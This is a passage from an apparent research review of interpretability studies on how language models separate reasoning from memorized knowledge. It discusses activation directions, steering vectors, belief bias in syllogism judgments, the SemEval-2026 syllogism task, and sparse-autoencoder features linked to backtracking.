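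On one word problem, the edit damaged only the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before the edit, the model worked out 80 and 160 and added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. After the edit, it wrote the same steps word for word but got 220. A tool that scored only how the solution was organized would rate the two traces equally.

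Merullo and colleagues could not settle why arithmetic suffers. A model of this size may have memorized many sums, or it may calculate them by a precise method that uses directions few other inputs need. Models can have such methods, as when one of Anthropic's models adds 36 and 59 by parallel routes. These explanations have different implications for reasoning quality, and the size of the drop cannot distinguish them.

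The edit barely affected accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model. This suggests that curvature reflects how widely the model uses something, regardless of what kind of thing it is.

The finding that logic survives the edit also needs qualification. Judging whether an argument is valid is the task closest to reasoning quality, but the model started at 54%, barely above the 50% or so expected from guessing, so its score after the edit is little evidence about validity. The gain on true-or-false expressions was only 12 questions out of 250. The seven-object puzzles are better evidence, since guessing would score about 14% and the edited model still scored 30.4%. But accuracy fell from 70.8% to 62.4% on a task about following directions, which also looks like reasoning.

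### Different activations

If recall and reasoning produced distinct patterns in a model's activations, a tool could detect them while the model runs. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern at the last token of a question, just before the model starts its answer. They computed a direction, r, by taking the average activation over questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5 + 2) * 3?", and subtracting the average over questions that call for memory, such as one asking for the capital of the USA.

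The researchers labeled most questions by their source, so all grade-school mathematics counted as reasoning. For a broad set of exam questions, GPT-4o scored each one from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers split the set at 0.5.

The direction r separated the two groups in four families of models with seven to nine billion parameters, across six datasets including Chinese questions and multilingual mathematics. A question's position along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's score at 0.84 in one Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Programming problems, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary between the groups.

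Hong and colleagues then used r as a steering vector, adding it for reasoning questions and subtracting it for memory questions. They tuned the strength on separate data. The largest gain was Gemma2-9B's, from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of the exam questions. On GSM8K, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points. Accuracy did not change for two of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers also tested steering on 184 questions whose position contradicted GPT-4o's score. Accuracy rose from 0% to 21%, but they had picked questions the model got wrong, so it could not have fallen.

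The labels describe what each question requires, not how the model handled it. If the direction only tracks question type, a reasoning question would fall on the reasoning side even when the model reasons badly about it. The wording alone also reveals the type, since one group is full of numbers and quantities while the other is full of names and places.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how well wording alone distinguishes reasoning questions from factual ones, and compared this with the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Results were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random reasoning question above a random factual one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In a first comparison of mathematics problems with questions about facts, question length alone scored 0.994. Nabi then built a set of 400 questions with similar lengths in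 both groups, which cut the score for length to 0.66. On this set, a single direction in the activations scored 1.00, and a classifier that saw only which words each question contained scored 0.991.

The activations could therefore add almost nothing. The direction may still reflect more than vocabulary, because in these datasets a real difference between reasoning and recall would come with a difference in vocabulary. But near-perfect separation is not evidence of a mechanism here. The study covers one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to the models Hong and colleagues used, although the weakness in the design probably does.

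Nabi also compared the model with a public version that had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. A direction computed on the trained version still separated the questions perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the old direction averaged 0.45, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A tool that kept using the old direction after training could be measuring something else.

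The other version of the premise is that models handle reasoning and stored knowledge in different layers. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) compared activations on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Some of the reasoning prompts came from linguistics olympiads. In one problem of this type, the solver works out the grammar of Chickasaw from a few sentences with English translations, then translates new sentences. This is a clever choice because the model's training data probably included very little Chickasaw, so the model can't simply recall the answer.

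Other prompts were less demanding. In one, the premises were that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the question was what continent Paris is in. A model could answer this from memory without using either premise.

The researchers identified the layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active in one type of task than the other, then switched off each group. Disabling the recall group lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning group lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Removing the same number of random parts lowered each score by about 2%. These results are better evidence than a difference in activity because they show that the model needed those parts. However, with 30 prompts per group, a drop of about 15 points is only four or five questions.

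The conclusion about layers is harder to accept. Fartale and colleagues report that early and middle layers mainly support recall and deep layers support reasoning. But in their cross-validated results, the layers specialized for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, and those specialized for recall range from 3 to 25. They also say in the abstract that the pattern holds for three model families, but they describe experiments on only one. The intervention is some evidence that recall and reasoning use partly separate components, but a larger study is needed before accepting that reasoning happens late in the network.

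### How recall and reasoning mix

All three premises treat stored knowledge as one thing that a researcher could set aside. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model has a single stored version of a fact. They followed 230 facts through 105 training checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, asking for each fact in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same store, a model that could recall a fact in one format should recall it in any other format it had already learned to handle. The model failed to do so in 47.9% of 1,031 test cases, and the figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%.

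They then looked for the parameters behind each fact in four other models. For every combination of fact and format, they trained a mask to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. Removing the set had to stop the model from answering correctly in that format without affecting its answers about the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. In OLMo-2 7B, removing the sets for countries' official languages reduced accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere.

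Two of the formats needed a step of reasoning. For example, one question asks for the capital of the country that contains the Kharga Oasis, so the model has to identify the country first. These formats also had their own parameters. On average, facts used in the second step were the easiest to remove without affecting the same facts in other formats. A model may therefore rely on different parts of its network when it uses a fact in an inference than when someone asks for the fact directly. A researcher who located a fact with direct questions and removed it could leave the version used in reasoning intact.

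Writing out reasoning also seems to change which parameters a model relies on to recall a fact. In Gemma-2-9B, using facts about which country a landmark is in, Elhelo and colleagues removed the parameters for one format and compared direct answers with answers after a written trace. Direct accuracy fell by 20 to 72%, but accuracy with a trace fell by only 12 to 30%. When they removed the parameters of whichever other format did the most damage, direct accuracy fell by at most 8%, while accuracy with a trace fell by 11 to 31%. The obvious explanation is that writing a trace gives the model several other ways to retrieve the fact, and makes it depend on them.

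These experiments cover well-known facts with a simple structure, and the traces were used to retrieve a fact rather than solve a difficult problem. Hochman and colleagues had already found that models often have several sets of layers that can retrieve the same fact. Elhelo and colleagues add that some of this variety depends on how a question asks for the fact, and that a trace can draw on more than one version of the fact.

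*Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that such a trace might help through factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the target fact easier to retrieve. The researchers extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had recalled while reasoning about a question and gave them back to the model as extra context. This helped it answer even with reasoning switched off. On questions like these, some of what looks like reasoning in a trace is a search through memory, and a tool that treats the whole trace as reasoning would misdescribe it.

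A model can also rely on recall for individual tokens within a calculation. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces STIM, a method for detecting this in OLMo-2 13B, whose training text is searchable. For a given token, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates and counts how often each followed the same preceding words in the training text. The token gets a high score for local memorization if the candidates' ranking by probability closely matches their ranking by frequency. Two other scores use words in the question and words earlier in the model's answer.

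In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list. It went through the items one by one, then wrongly wrote that pitanga was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the local score for the "5" was 0.81, against 0.24 and 0.03 for the other two sources. The model seems to have completed a familiar phrase where it needed the result of its count.

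Li and colleagues report that local memorization was the dominant source for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This doesn't mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors, because one of the three scores is always the highest. Picking the token with the highest score in a faulty step found a wrong token 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a random pick. The signal is real but weak, and the result depends on labels from two other models, one that found the faulty step and one that found the wrong token in it.

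The study found that correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, while incorrect steps scored higher on problems with unusual numbers or formats. Familiar patterns are often right in familiar situations, so a memorization detector would flag good steps as well as bad ones. The scores also can't show that a model remembered a phrase instead of working it out, because the correct continuation is often the common one.

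The last piece of contrary evidence concerns how memory depends on reasoning. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers planted in a small share of the examples. One example might give 7143 as the sum of 3012 and 2473, when the correct sum is 5485. No rule produces 7143, so the model can only memorize it.

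The model first learned to add, and by step 4,000 of training it gave the correct sums even for the examples with planted errors, although it had never seen those sums. It switched to the planted answers later. For these examples, the researchers then converted the finished model's activations at each layer directly into a prediction of the first digit. At layer 2, the prediction matched the correct sum about half the time and the planted answer about 10% of the time. At layer 3, it almost always matched the planted answer. So the finished model still computed the correct sum before replacing it with the memorized answer.

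Memorization also depended on the intermediate steps of reasoning. In a second task, Du and colleagues asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer correctly, the model has to identify the mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush. When the researchers erased the information about the mentor from the activations, the model got worse at producing correct answers. It also got worse, though less so, at producing memorized wrong answers, which don't require identifying the mentor.

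In the addition model, one neuron that responded to sums within certain ranges kept nearly the same pattern after memorization, except that its activity for one planted example fell from 2.07 to 0.18. This shows that memorized content can be a small exception built into a reasoning mechanism. The reasoning did not depend on the memorized content, though. When the researchers restored the neuron activity from before memorization, the model's preference for the planted answers dropped sharply, but it still added new numbers correctly. These networks are tiny and answer without a written trace, and a large model may store its mistakes differently.

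### General methods and narrow ones

Hong and colleagues ran one experiment in which vocabulary is much less of a problem. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark tests generality by generating 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and other details.

Adding the reasoning direction raised accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in all four models. Subtracting it reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a mild subtraction raised GSM8K scores slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K problems during training and could rely on memory when the direction was weak. Because the two sets are worded almost identically, this is much better evidence that models keep reasoning apart from stored knowledge than the separation between mathematics and trivia. But unfamiliar numbers might make a problem more sensitive to any disturbance of the activations,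 which would produce a similar gap without a switch to memory.

The rest of the evidence fits a distinction between general and narrow computations better than one between reasoning and knowledge. This distinction explains why a web page about slopes influences many slope problems while a page about Mount Everest influences few other questions. It also explains why recall of rare facts declined more than recall of common ones when Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature weights, and why arithmetic, which may need narrowly used directions, also got worse. The distinction is a matter of degree, and the same task could rely on more general or more narrow computations in a larger model or after more training.

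No experiment so far has found a part of a model that is used only for reasoning, so tool builders can't rely on the network's structure to keep factual content out of their measurements. They have to control for it by comparing good and bad reasoning about the same facts in nearly the same words.

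## Validity and plausibility

Syllogisms let researchers compare good and bad reasoning about the same facts in nearly the same words. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk." Each statement links two of the argument's three terms with "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". Whether the conclusion follows depends only on this structure, so a researcher can replace the nouns to make the conclusion true or false without changing the argument's validity.

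The whale argument is valid although its conclusion is false. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid although its conclusion is true, like the earlier argument that Spain is a monarchy. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) uses these examples to illustrate belief bias, the human tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. Psychologists have studied this bias since at least 1983.

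*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported a similar bias in language models. A content effect occurs when an argument's subject matter influences a judgment that should depend only on the argument's form. The relevant aspect of subject matter here is plausibility, which is whether a statement is or seems true in the real world.

### Measuring the content effect

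The most detailed study of what happens inside the models is by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They took all 64 combinations of premise forms, of which 27 allow a valid conclusion, and filled them with ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. This gave 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters labeled arguments "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. Two of the models had these accuracies when they answered immediately:

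| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 97.33% |
| Valid | False | 60.92% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | False | 98.04% | 97.06% |
| Invalid | True | 67.50% | 90.83% |

The content effect (CE) is the average advantage a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer. With A for accuracy, the formula is:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

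For Qwen2.5-32B, this is ½ [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = 34.81 percentage points, or 0.348. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and 1 means it completely determines the verdict. Qwen3-14B scored 0.213, mostly because it rejected valid arguments with false conclusions.

Bertolazzi's formula compares valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid ones only with other invalid ones. A simpler measure can mistake a habit of answering "invalid" for belief bias. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and subtracted accuracy where logic and belief conflict from accuracy where they agree. The largest difference was 46.9 points, for Llama 3.2 3B. But their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A program that always answered "invalid"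 would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent bias of 52 points. Bertolazzi's formula would give the same program a score of zero. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid syllogisms, so most of its measured bias probably comes from a habit of answering "invalid".

This problem hardly affects the strongest models in the study, because they made few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B each judged more than 99% of the arguments correctly, with a difference of less than one point. By late 2025, the bias had almost disappeared from the best models' answers to simple syllogisms.

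Written reasoning also reduced the bias in weaker models. In the tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues, it cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without written reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. Qwen3-32B was the exception, going from 0.063 to 0.064.

### Two directions that overlap

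To find out why plausibility affects verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a direction for each concept at every layer, using the activations at the last token before the answer:

validity direction = mean(arguments called valid) − mean(arguments called invalid)

plausibility direction = mean(statements called true) − mean(statements called false)

The plausibility direction came from a separate task, in which the models judged single statements such as "All evergreens are pines". The researchers then used each direction as a steering vector, always pushing against the model's original answer, and counted how many answers flipped. In late layers, each vector flipped nearly every answer in its own task.

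In the layers where steering worked well, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64 in the two main models (elsewhere the paper gives the lower figure as 0.48). Bertolazzi and colleagues also computed directions for two control tasks, judging whether a request is harmful and whether one term is broader than another. The validity direction's cosine similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with one control direction and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

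Adding the plausibility vector could also make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the validity vector could make it call a false statement true. In nine of the ten models, this kind of steering flipped more than 75% of answers at one or more layers. Models and prompts whose validity and plausibility directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect.

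Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility because they represent the two in similar ways. The cross-steering is good evidence that the directions affect both kinds of answer, but it is less certain what the directions represent.

One reason is that the directions come from the models' own classifications, which already contain the bias. If the four groups of arguments were the same size, about 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33% of those it classified as invalid. Subtracting the averages would then mix some plausibility into the validity direction, more so in a more biased model. This could account for part of the correlation with the content effect. But it can't account for all of the overlap, because when the model writes out its reasoning, the figures are about 55% and 45% and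 the directions are still similar.

The other reason is that "valid" and "true" both confirm a claim, while the model doesn't have to confirm or reject a claim in either control task. The shared direction might therefore represent something like "yes". In a better control, the model would confirm or reject an unrelated claim, such as that a sentence has five words.

Research on truth probes makes this a serious possibility. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared prompts that only stated a claim with prompts that asked whether it was correct. For simple facts, the truth directions from the two kinds of prompt were nearly unrelated, but the directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic also separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt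 asked for a verdict, but it transferred poorly when the prompt did not. Either a common direction for verdicts or a common representation of correctness would explain this. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found distinct directions for a model's knowledge of whether a mathematics problem is solvable and for its stated answer, so a probe trained on stated answers may miss that knowledge.

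### Why the bias shrinks but the overlap remains

Written reasoning nearly removed the content effect in most models, but it did not detectably change the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. The plausibility vector could still change validity verdicts. If the overlap between the directions causes the content effect, it is odd that the effect nearly disappeared while the overlap remained.

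One explanation is that written reasoning makes the verdicts more decisive. Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted activations from Qwen2.5-32B. When the model answered immediately, many arguments were close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". After written reasoning, the arguments formed tighter groups farther from the boundary. Suppose positive scores mean "valid" and an implausible conclusion lowers the score by 2. A valid argument with a score of 1 would fall to −1 and get the wrong verdict, but one with a score of 5 would fall to 3 and still get the right one. Cosine similarity would be the same in both cases because it measures the angle between directions. This is the most direct explanation, but the evidence for it is a visual comparison of plots.

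Another possibility is that the researchers measured the activations too late. By the end of a trace, the model has usually written whether the conclusion follows, and it may only need to copy that verdict. The directions at the last token could then represent the answer being reported, while the reasoning that removed the bias happened many tokens earlier. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest tracking validity and plausibility through the whole trace, which would help to test this.

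The bias may also come from different components than the logic does. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) identified a circuit, a small set of connected components, that a model used for syllogisms written with symbols. The model also needed this circuit for syllogisms in ordinary words, but the circuit alone could not restore performance when the content conflicted with common beliefs. This suggests that other attention heads introduce the bias. Writing out the steps might reduce the influence of those heads, though the experiment did not test that.

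These explanations are compatible, but none of them explains why the overlap exists. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data, though they did not test this. They suggest that people who write down valid arguments usually start from true premises, so the training data contains few valid arguments with false premises, and a model may learn to associate validity with truth.

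### Steering against the bias

If a shared direction causes the bias, changing the activations should reduce it. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations over all the validity prompts, subtracted the average over all the plausibility prompts, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. The model made almost as many errors as before, though they depended less on plausibility, so a low content effect is not enough to show good reasoning.

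In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The 96.70% figure is identical to the accuracy reported for the same model with written reasoning, so it could be a copying error. For each model, the researchers picked the layer where the intervention worked best, which probably makes the results somewhat optimistic.

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used about 16,000 syllogisms and eight models of up to nine billion parameters. They built a steering vector by taking a model's average activation on arguments it judged correctly and subtracting its average on those it judged wrongly. Adding a fixed multiple of this vector raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58.17% to 73.56%. Their measure of the content effect, which also counts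 any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, fell from 44.04 to 6.35 points.

Fixed steering did not help Llama 3.2 3B, because it improved accuracy on valid arguments at the expense of invalid ones, or the reverse. The researchers therefore made the direction of the push depend on the argument:

1. They saved the activations for a set of training arguments, along with the correct label for each.
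2. For a new argument, they found the saved activations most similar to its own and took a majority vote of their labels.
3. If the vote was "valid", they steered toward "valid", and otherwise toward "invalid".

This raised accuracy from 77.79% to 92.60% and cut the content effect from 17.50 to 4.04. The method is in effect a validity detector that can overrule the model's answer. The gains mean the activations contained information about validity that the model didn't fully use, which is encouraging for anyone building a detector. But the training and test arguments used the same logical forms, so the vote may have worked by recognizing familiar templates.

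The results on other tasks were mixed, so the steering vectors did not change a general ability to reason. Valentino and colleagues applied fixed vectors from the syllogisms to ProntoQA, which tests deductions from several premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

### The 2026 competition

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, included a shared task on separating the form of an argument from its content. Entrants had to judge whether syllogisms in English and 11 other languages were valid, and in some parts of the task they also had to ignore irrelevant premises. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The correct answer is "invalid" because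 the conclusion, though true, doesn't follow from the premises.

Several successful systems avoided the problem by not relying on the language model to judge validity. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduced each argument to its structure and applied fixed rules. The system finished in the top five in three of the task's four parts. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on the basic English part by extracting each argument's form and looking it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. This is a sensible way to judge syllogisms, but it reveals little about how a language model represents validity.

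In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) used a four-billion-parameter language model to translate arguments into formal logic and an automated theorem prover to judge their validity. On their validation data, this system was 95.83% accurate, with a content effect of 2.28 points. When the language model judged the translated formulas instead of the prover, accuracy fell to 79.22% and the content effect rose to 20.21 points. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so formal notation alone did not remove the content.

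Kartáč and colleagues also found a flaw in the competition's scoring. The test set for the basic part had only 191 arguments, or about 48 in each of the four groups. Even a model with the same true accuracy in every group would show differences by chance. For accuracy a and N arguments per group, they derived the content effect to expect from an unbiased model:

expected content effect ≈ 200 √(a(1 − a) / πN)

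With a = 0.98 and N = 48, an unbiased model would show a content effect of about 2.3 points by chance. The competition divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so this model would score 98 / (1 + ln 3.3), or about 45, while a perfect model would score 100. Only four entries in this part had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. Most of the ranking among good systems is therefore weak evidence about bias.

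The labels had errors as well. Of the system's 21 mistakes on the validation data, ten were on items with the wrong label. One was the argument that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so there are no birds that aren't flightless. This is valid, but it was labeled invalid.

### Consequences for probes

A probe trained to detect validity may be detecting plausibility instead. Suppose that 90% of the valid arguments in a training set have true conclusions and 90% of the invalid ones have false conclusions. A probe that only detected whether the conclusion was true would be 90% accurate without using any logic. It would misclassify every valid argument with a false conclusion and every invalid argument with a true one. A validity detector needs separate scores on these two groups, since an overall average can hide the failure.

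Even when valid and invalid arguments are matched on the truth of their conclusions, their premises can differ. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, while an invalid argument can reach a false conclusion from true premises. A probe could therefore pass part of the test by detecting false premises. It helps to include arguments such as "All cats are fish; all fish are mammals; therefore all cats are mammals", which is valid and has a true conclusion but two false premises.

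Conversely, a probe trained to detect truth may respond to what follows from the context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), models read descriptions of a picture they could not see, such as four children playing in water, followed by a claim that the children are wet. No stored fact could settle the claim, so a probe could judge it only from the description. The truth probes responded to such premises, as a measure of inference should, but also to irrelevant ones. Shifting a premise's activations along the truth direction changed the probe's score for the claim that followed, so the direction seems to play some part in inference. Schouten and colleagues used Llama 2 and an early OLMo model, and newer models may behave differently.

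Truth probes are also unreliable when reasoning takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step arithmetic worked well on new one-step problems, much less well on two-step problems, and worse still on three-step ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that representations of truth degrade when a statement's wording changes superficially. A low truth score for a step in a trace could therefore mean that the step is false, that it doesn't follow, or only that its wording is unusual.

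Even a probe that passed all these tests on syllogisms might not work on ordinary arguments. A syllogism states every premise, has three terms and takes one of a few forms that fit in a lookup table. Ordinary arguments leave premises out, and their evidence usually supports the conclusion only to some degree. Plausibility is also useful in ordinary reasoning, since an absurd conclusion is a good reason to look for a mistake. A model that ignored plausibility completely would be better at syllogisms but possibly worse at most other reasoning. Valentino and colleagues tested steering on Rulebreakers, a set of problems where formal logic and sensible inference can lead to different conclusions. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 85.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 40.2% to 38.6% for Llama 3.2 1B, and did not change for Qwen 2.5 7B.

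## What counts as an internal feature of reasoning

Many researchers have searched models for the operations in a reasoning trace rather than for validity, which is a property of an argument. These operations include backtracking (abandoning one approach for another), checking a result and planning the next steps. If a model had a recognizable feature for each operation, a tool could show what the model was doing at each point in a trace.

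Researchers usually run a model on text that contains a reasoning operation and on text that doesn't, and look for the direction or feature whose activation differs most. Then they steer with it to see whether the model's behavior changes. This method can pick out the wrong feature, because reasoning traces differ from ordinary text in many ways. They are full of words such as "wait" and "maybe", so a feature that only detected those words would show a large difference. Steering might still seem to confirm that the feature represents reasoning, because a model that writes "wait" more often will probably reconsider more often.

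### Steering a model to backtrack

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied three models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the traces of its reasoning model R1. They collected traces for 500 tasks, including logic puzzles and probability problems, and had GPT-4o label each part of a trace with one of six behaviors. For example, in a trace for a riddle about what has cities but no houses, GPT-4o labeled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps" as backtracking.

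They computed a steering vector for each behavior at every layer by taking the average activation where the behavior occurs and subtracting the average over the full dataset. The average for the behavior included the token just before each labeled passage, since the model may already be switching to the behavior there. They chose a layer by estimating how much adding the vector would change the model's next-token probabilities. They ignored early layers where the vectors resembled the representations of particular tokens. This was sensible, because such a vector might detect only a word like "wait" rather than the behavior.

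On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples made these behaviors more common, and subtracting the vectors made them rarer. This is good evidence that the vectors influence what the model writes. But the researchers measured how much of the text showed each behavior, not whether the reasoning improved. They also didn't try to steer deduction, the operation most closely related to validity, because they considered it too fundamental to any language model for the experiment to make sense.

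The backtracking vector may also represent something other than backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that adding a vector from the base model (the model before training on reasoning traces) to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as well as a vector from the reasoning model itself. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model. The direction therefore existed before the behavior did, and the paper suggests that it represents a more abstract concept that the two models use differently. Doubt about the current approach is an obvious candidate, and it would be consistent with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that their vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar.

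### Features chosen by their words

Other researchers have looked for reasoning operations with sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as combinations of a few active features. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents features from the full R1 model that seem to correspond to behaviors such as backtracking. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) developed an automatic way to find such features, described in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the three models that Venhoff and colleagues had steered.

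1. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that were much more common in the traces and seemed to signal reasoning.
2. They gave each feature a score, called ReasonScore, for how strongly its activity was concentrated around those words, from two tokens before to three tokens after.
3. They took the 200 features with the highest scores, examined the text that activated each one, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

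The score for a feature is:

ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the sum of all features' averages. H is close to 0 if the feature responds to only one of the ten words and 1 if it responds to all of them equally. H therefore penalizes a feature that detects only "wait", but a feature that detected all ten words would score very well.

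Galichin and colleagues then amplified each of the 46 features while the model solved MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. The researchers also tested the best nine, and one that shortened the traces, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The table gives results for four of these features, with the average trace length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

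| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The paper's summary reports a 2.2-point gain in accuracy and traces that were 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the accuracy gain, and feature 16778 produced the longest traces. The largest gain on any single benchmark came from feature 61104, which shortened traces on all three benchmarks. So the results don't support the simple explanation that amplifying a feature makes the model think better by making it think for longer.

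The gains are also less certain than they look. The rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME amounts to four more problems solved. The MATH-500 scores are probably too high because the researchers had picked most of these features for doing well on MATH-500. Most of the GPQA scores rose, which is encouraging, but only by one to four points.

A separate experiment is better evidence that the features are more than word detectors. Galichin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the base model and ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, with reasoning traces, or with both. None of the 46 features appeared with the base model and ordinary text. Only 4% appeared with the base model and reasoning traces, even though the traces contained the words that word detectors would respond to. With both the reasoning model and the traces, 51 to 60% appeared, depending on the order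 of training.

However, a feature counted as present only if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the new autoencoder. A direction that rotated during training could therefore look like a new one. The backtracking vector derived from a base model suggests that at least some of the relevant directions existed earlier.

### Swapping features between prompts

In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared two prompts for the same problem instead of two kinds of text. One prompt began with three worked examples and the other contained only the problem. They used problems from GSM8K and two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, which have 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

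The researchers took the activations at layer 2 for the last token of each prompt and rewrote them as sparse features. They copied some features from the run with examples into the run without them, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In one setting with the larger model, copying two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, which makes the answer about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often hurt.

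In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most between the two prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. If that is right, a contrastive search that keeps only the largest differences will miss much of that information.

Mismatched feature numbers might explain this result. Each type of prompt had its own separately trained autoencoder, so feature 500 in one has no particular relation to feature 500 in the other. If the swaps mixed the two numberings, the ranking would mean little and random features could easily do as well. The model also hadn't written any reasoning when the swap took place, so the experiment is about how worked examples prepare a model to answer. It doesn't identify a feature for any particular operation.

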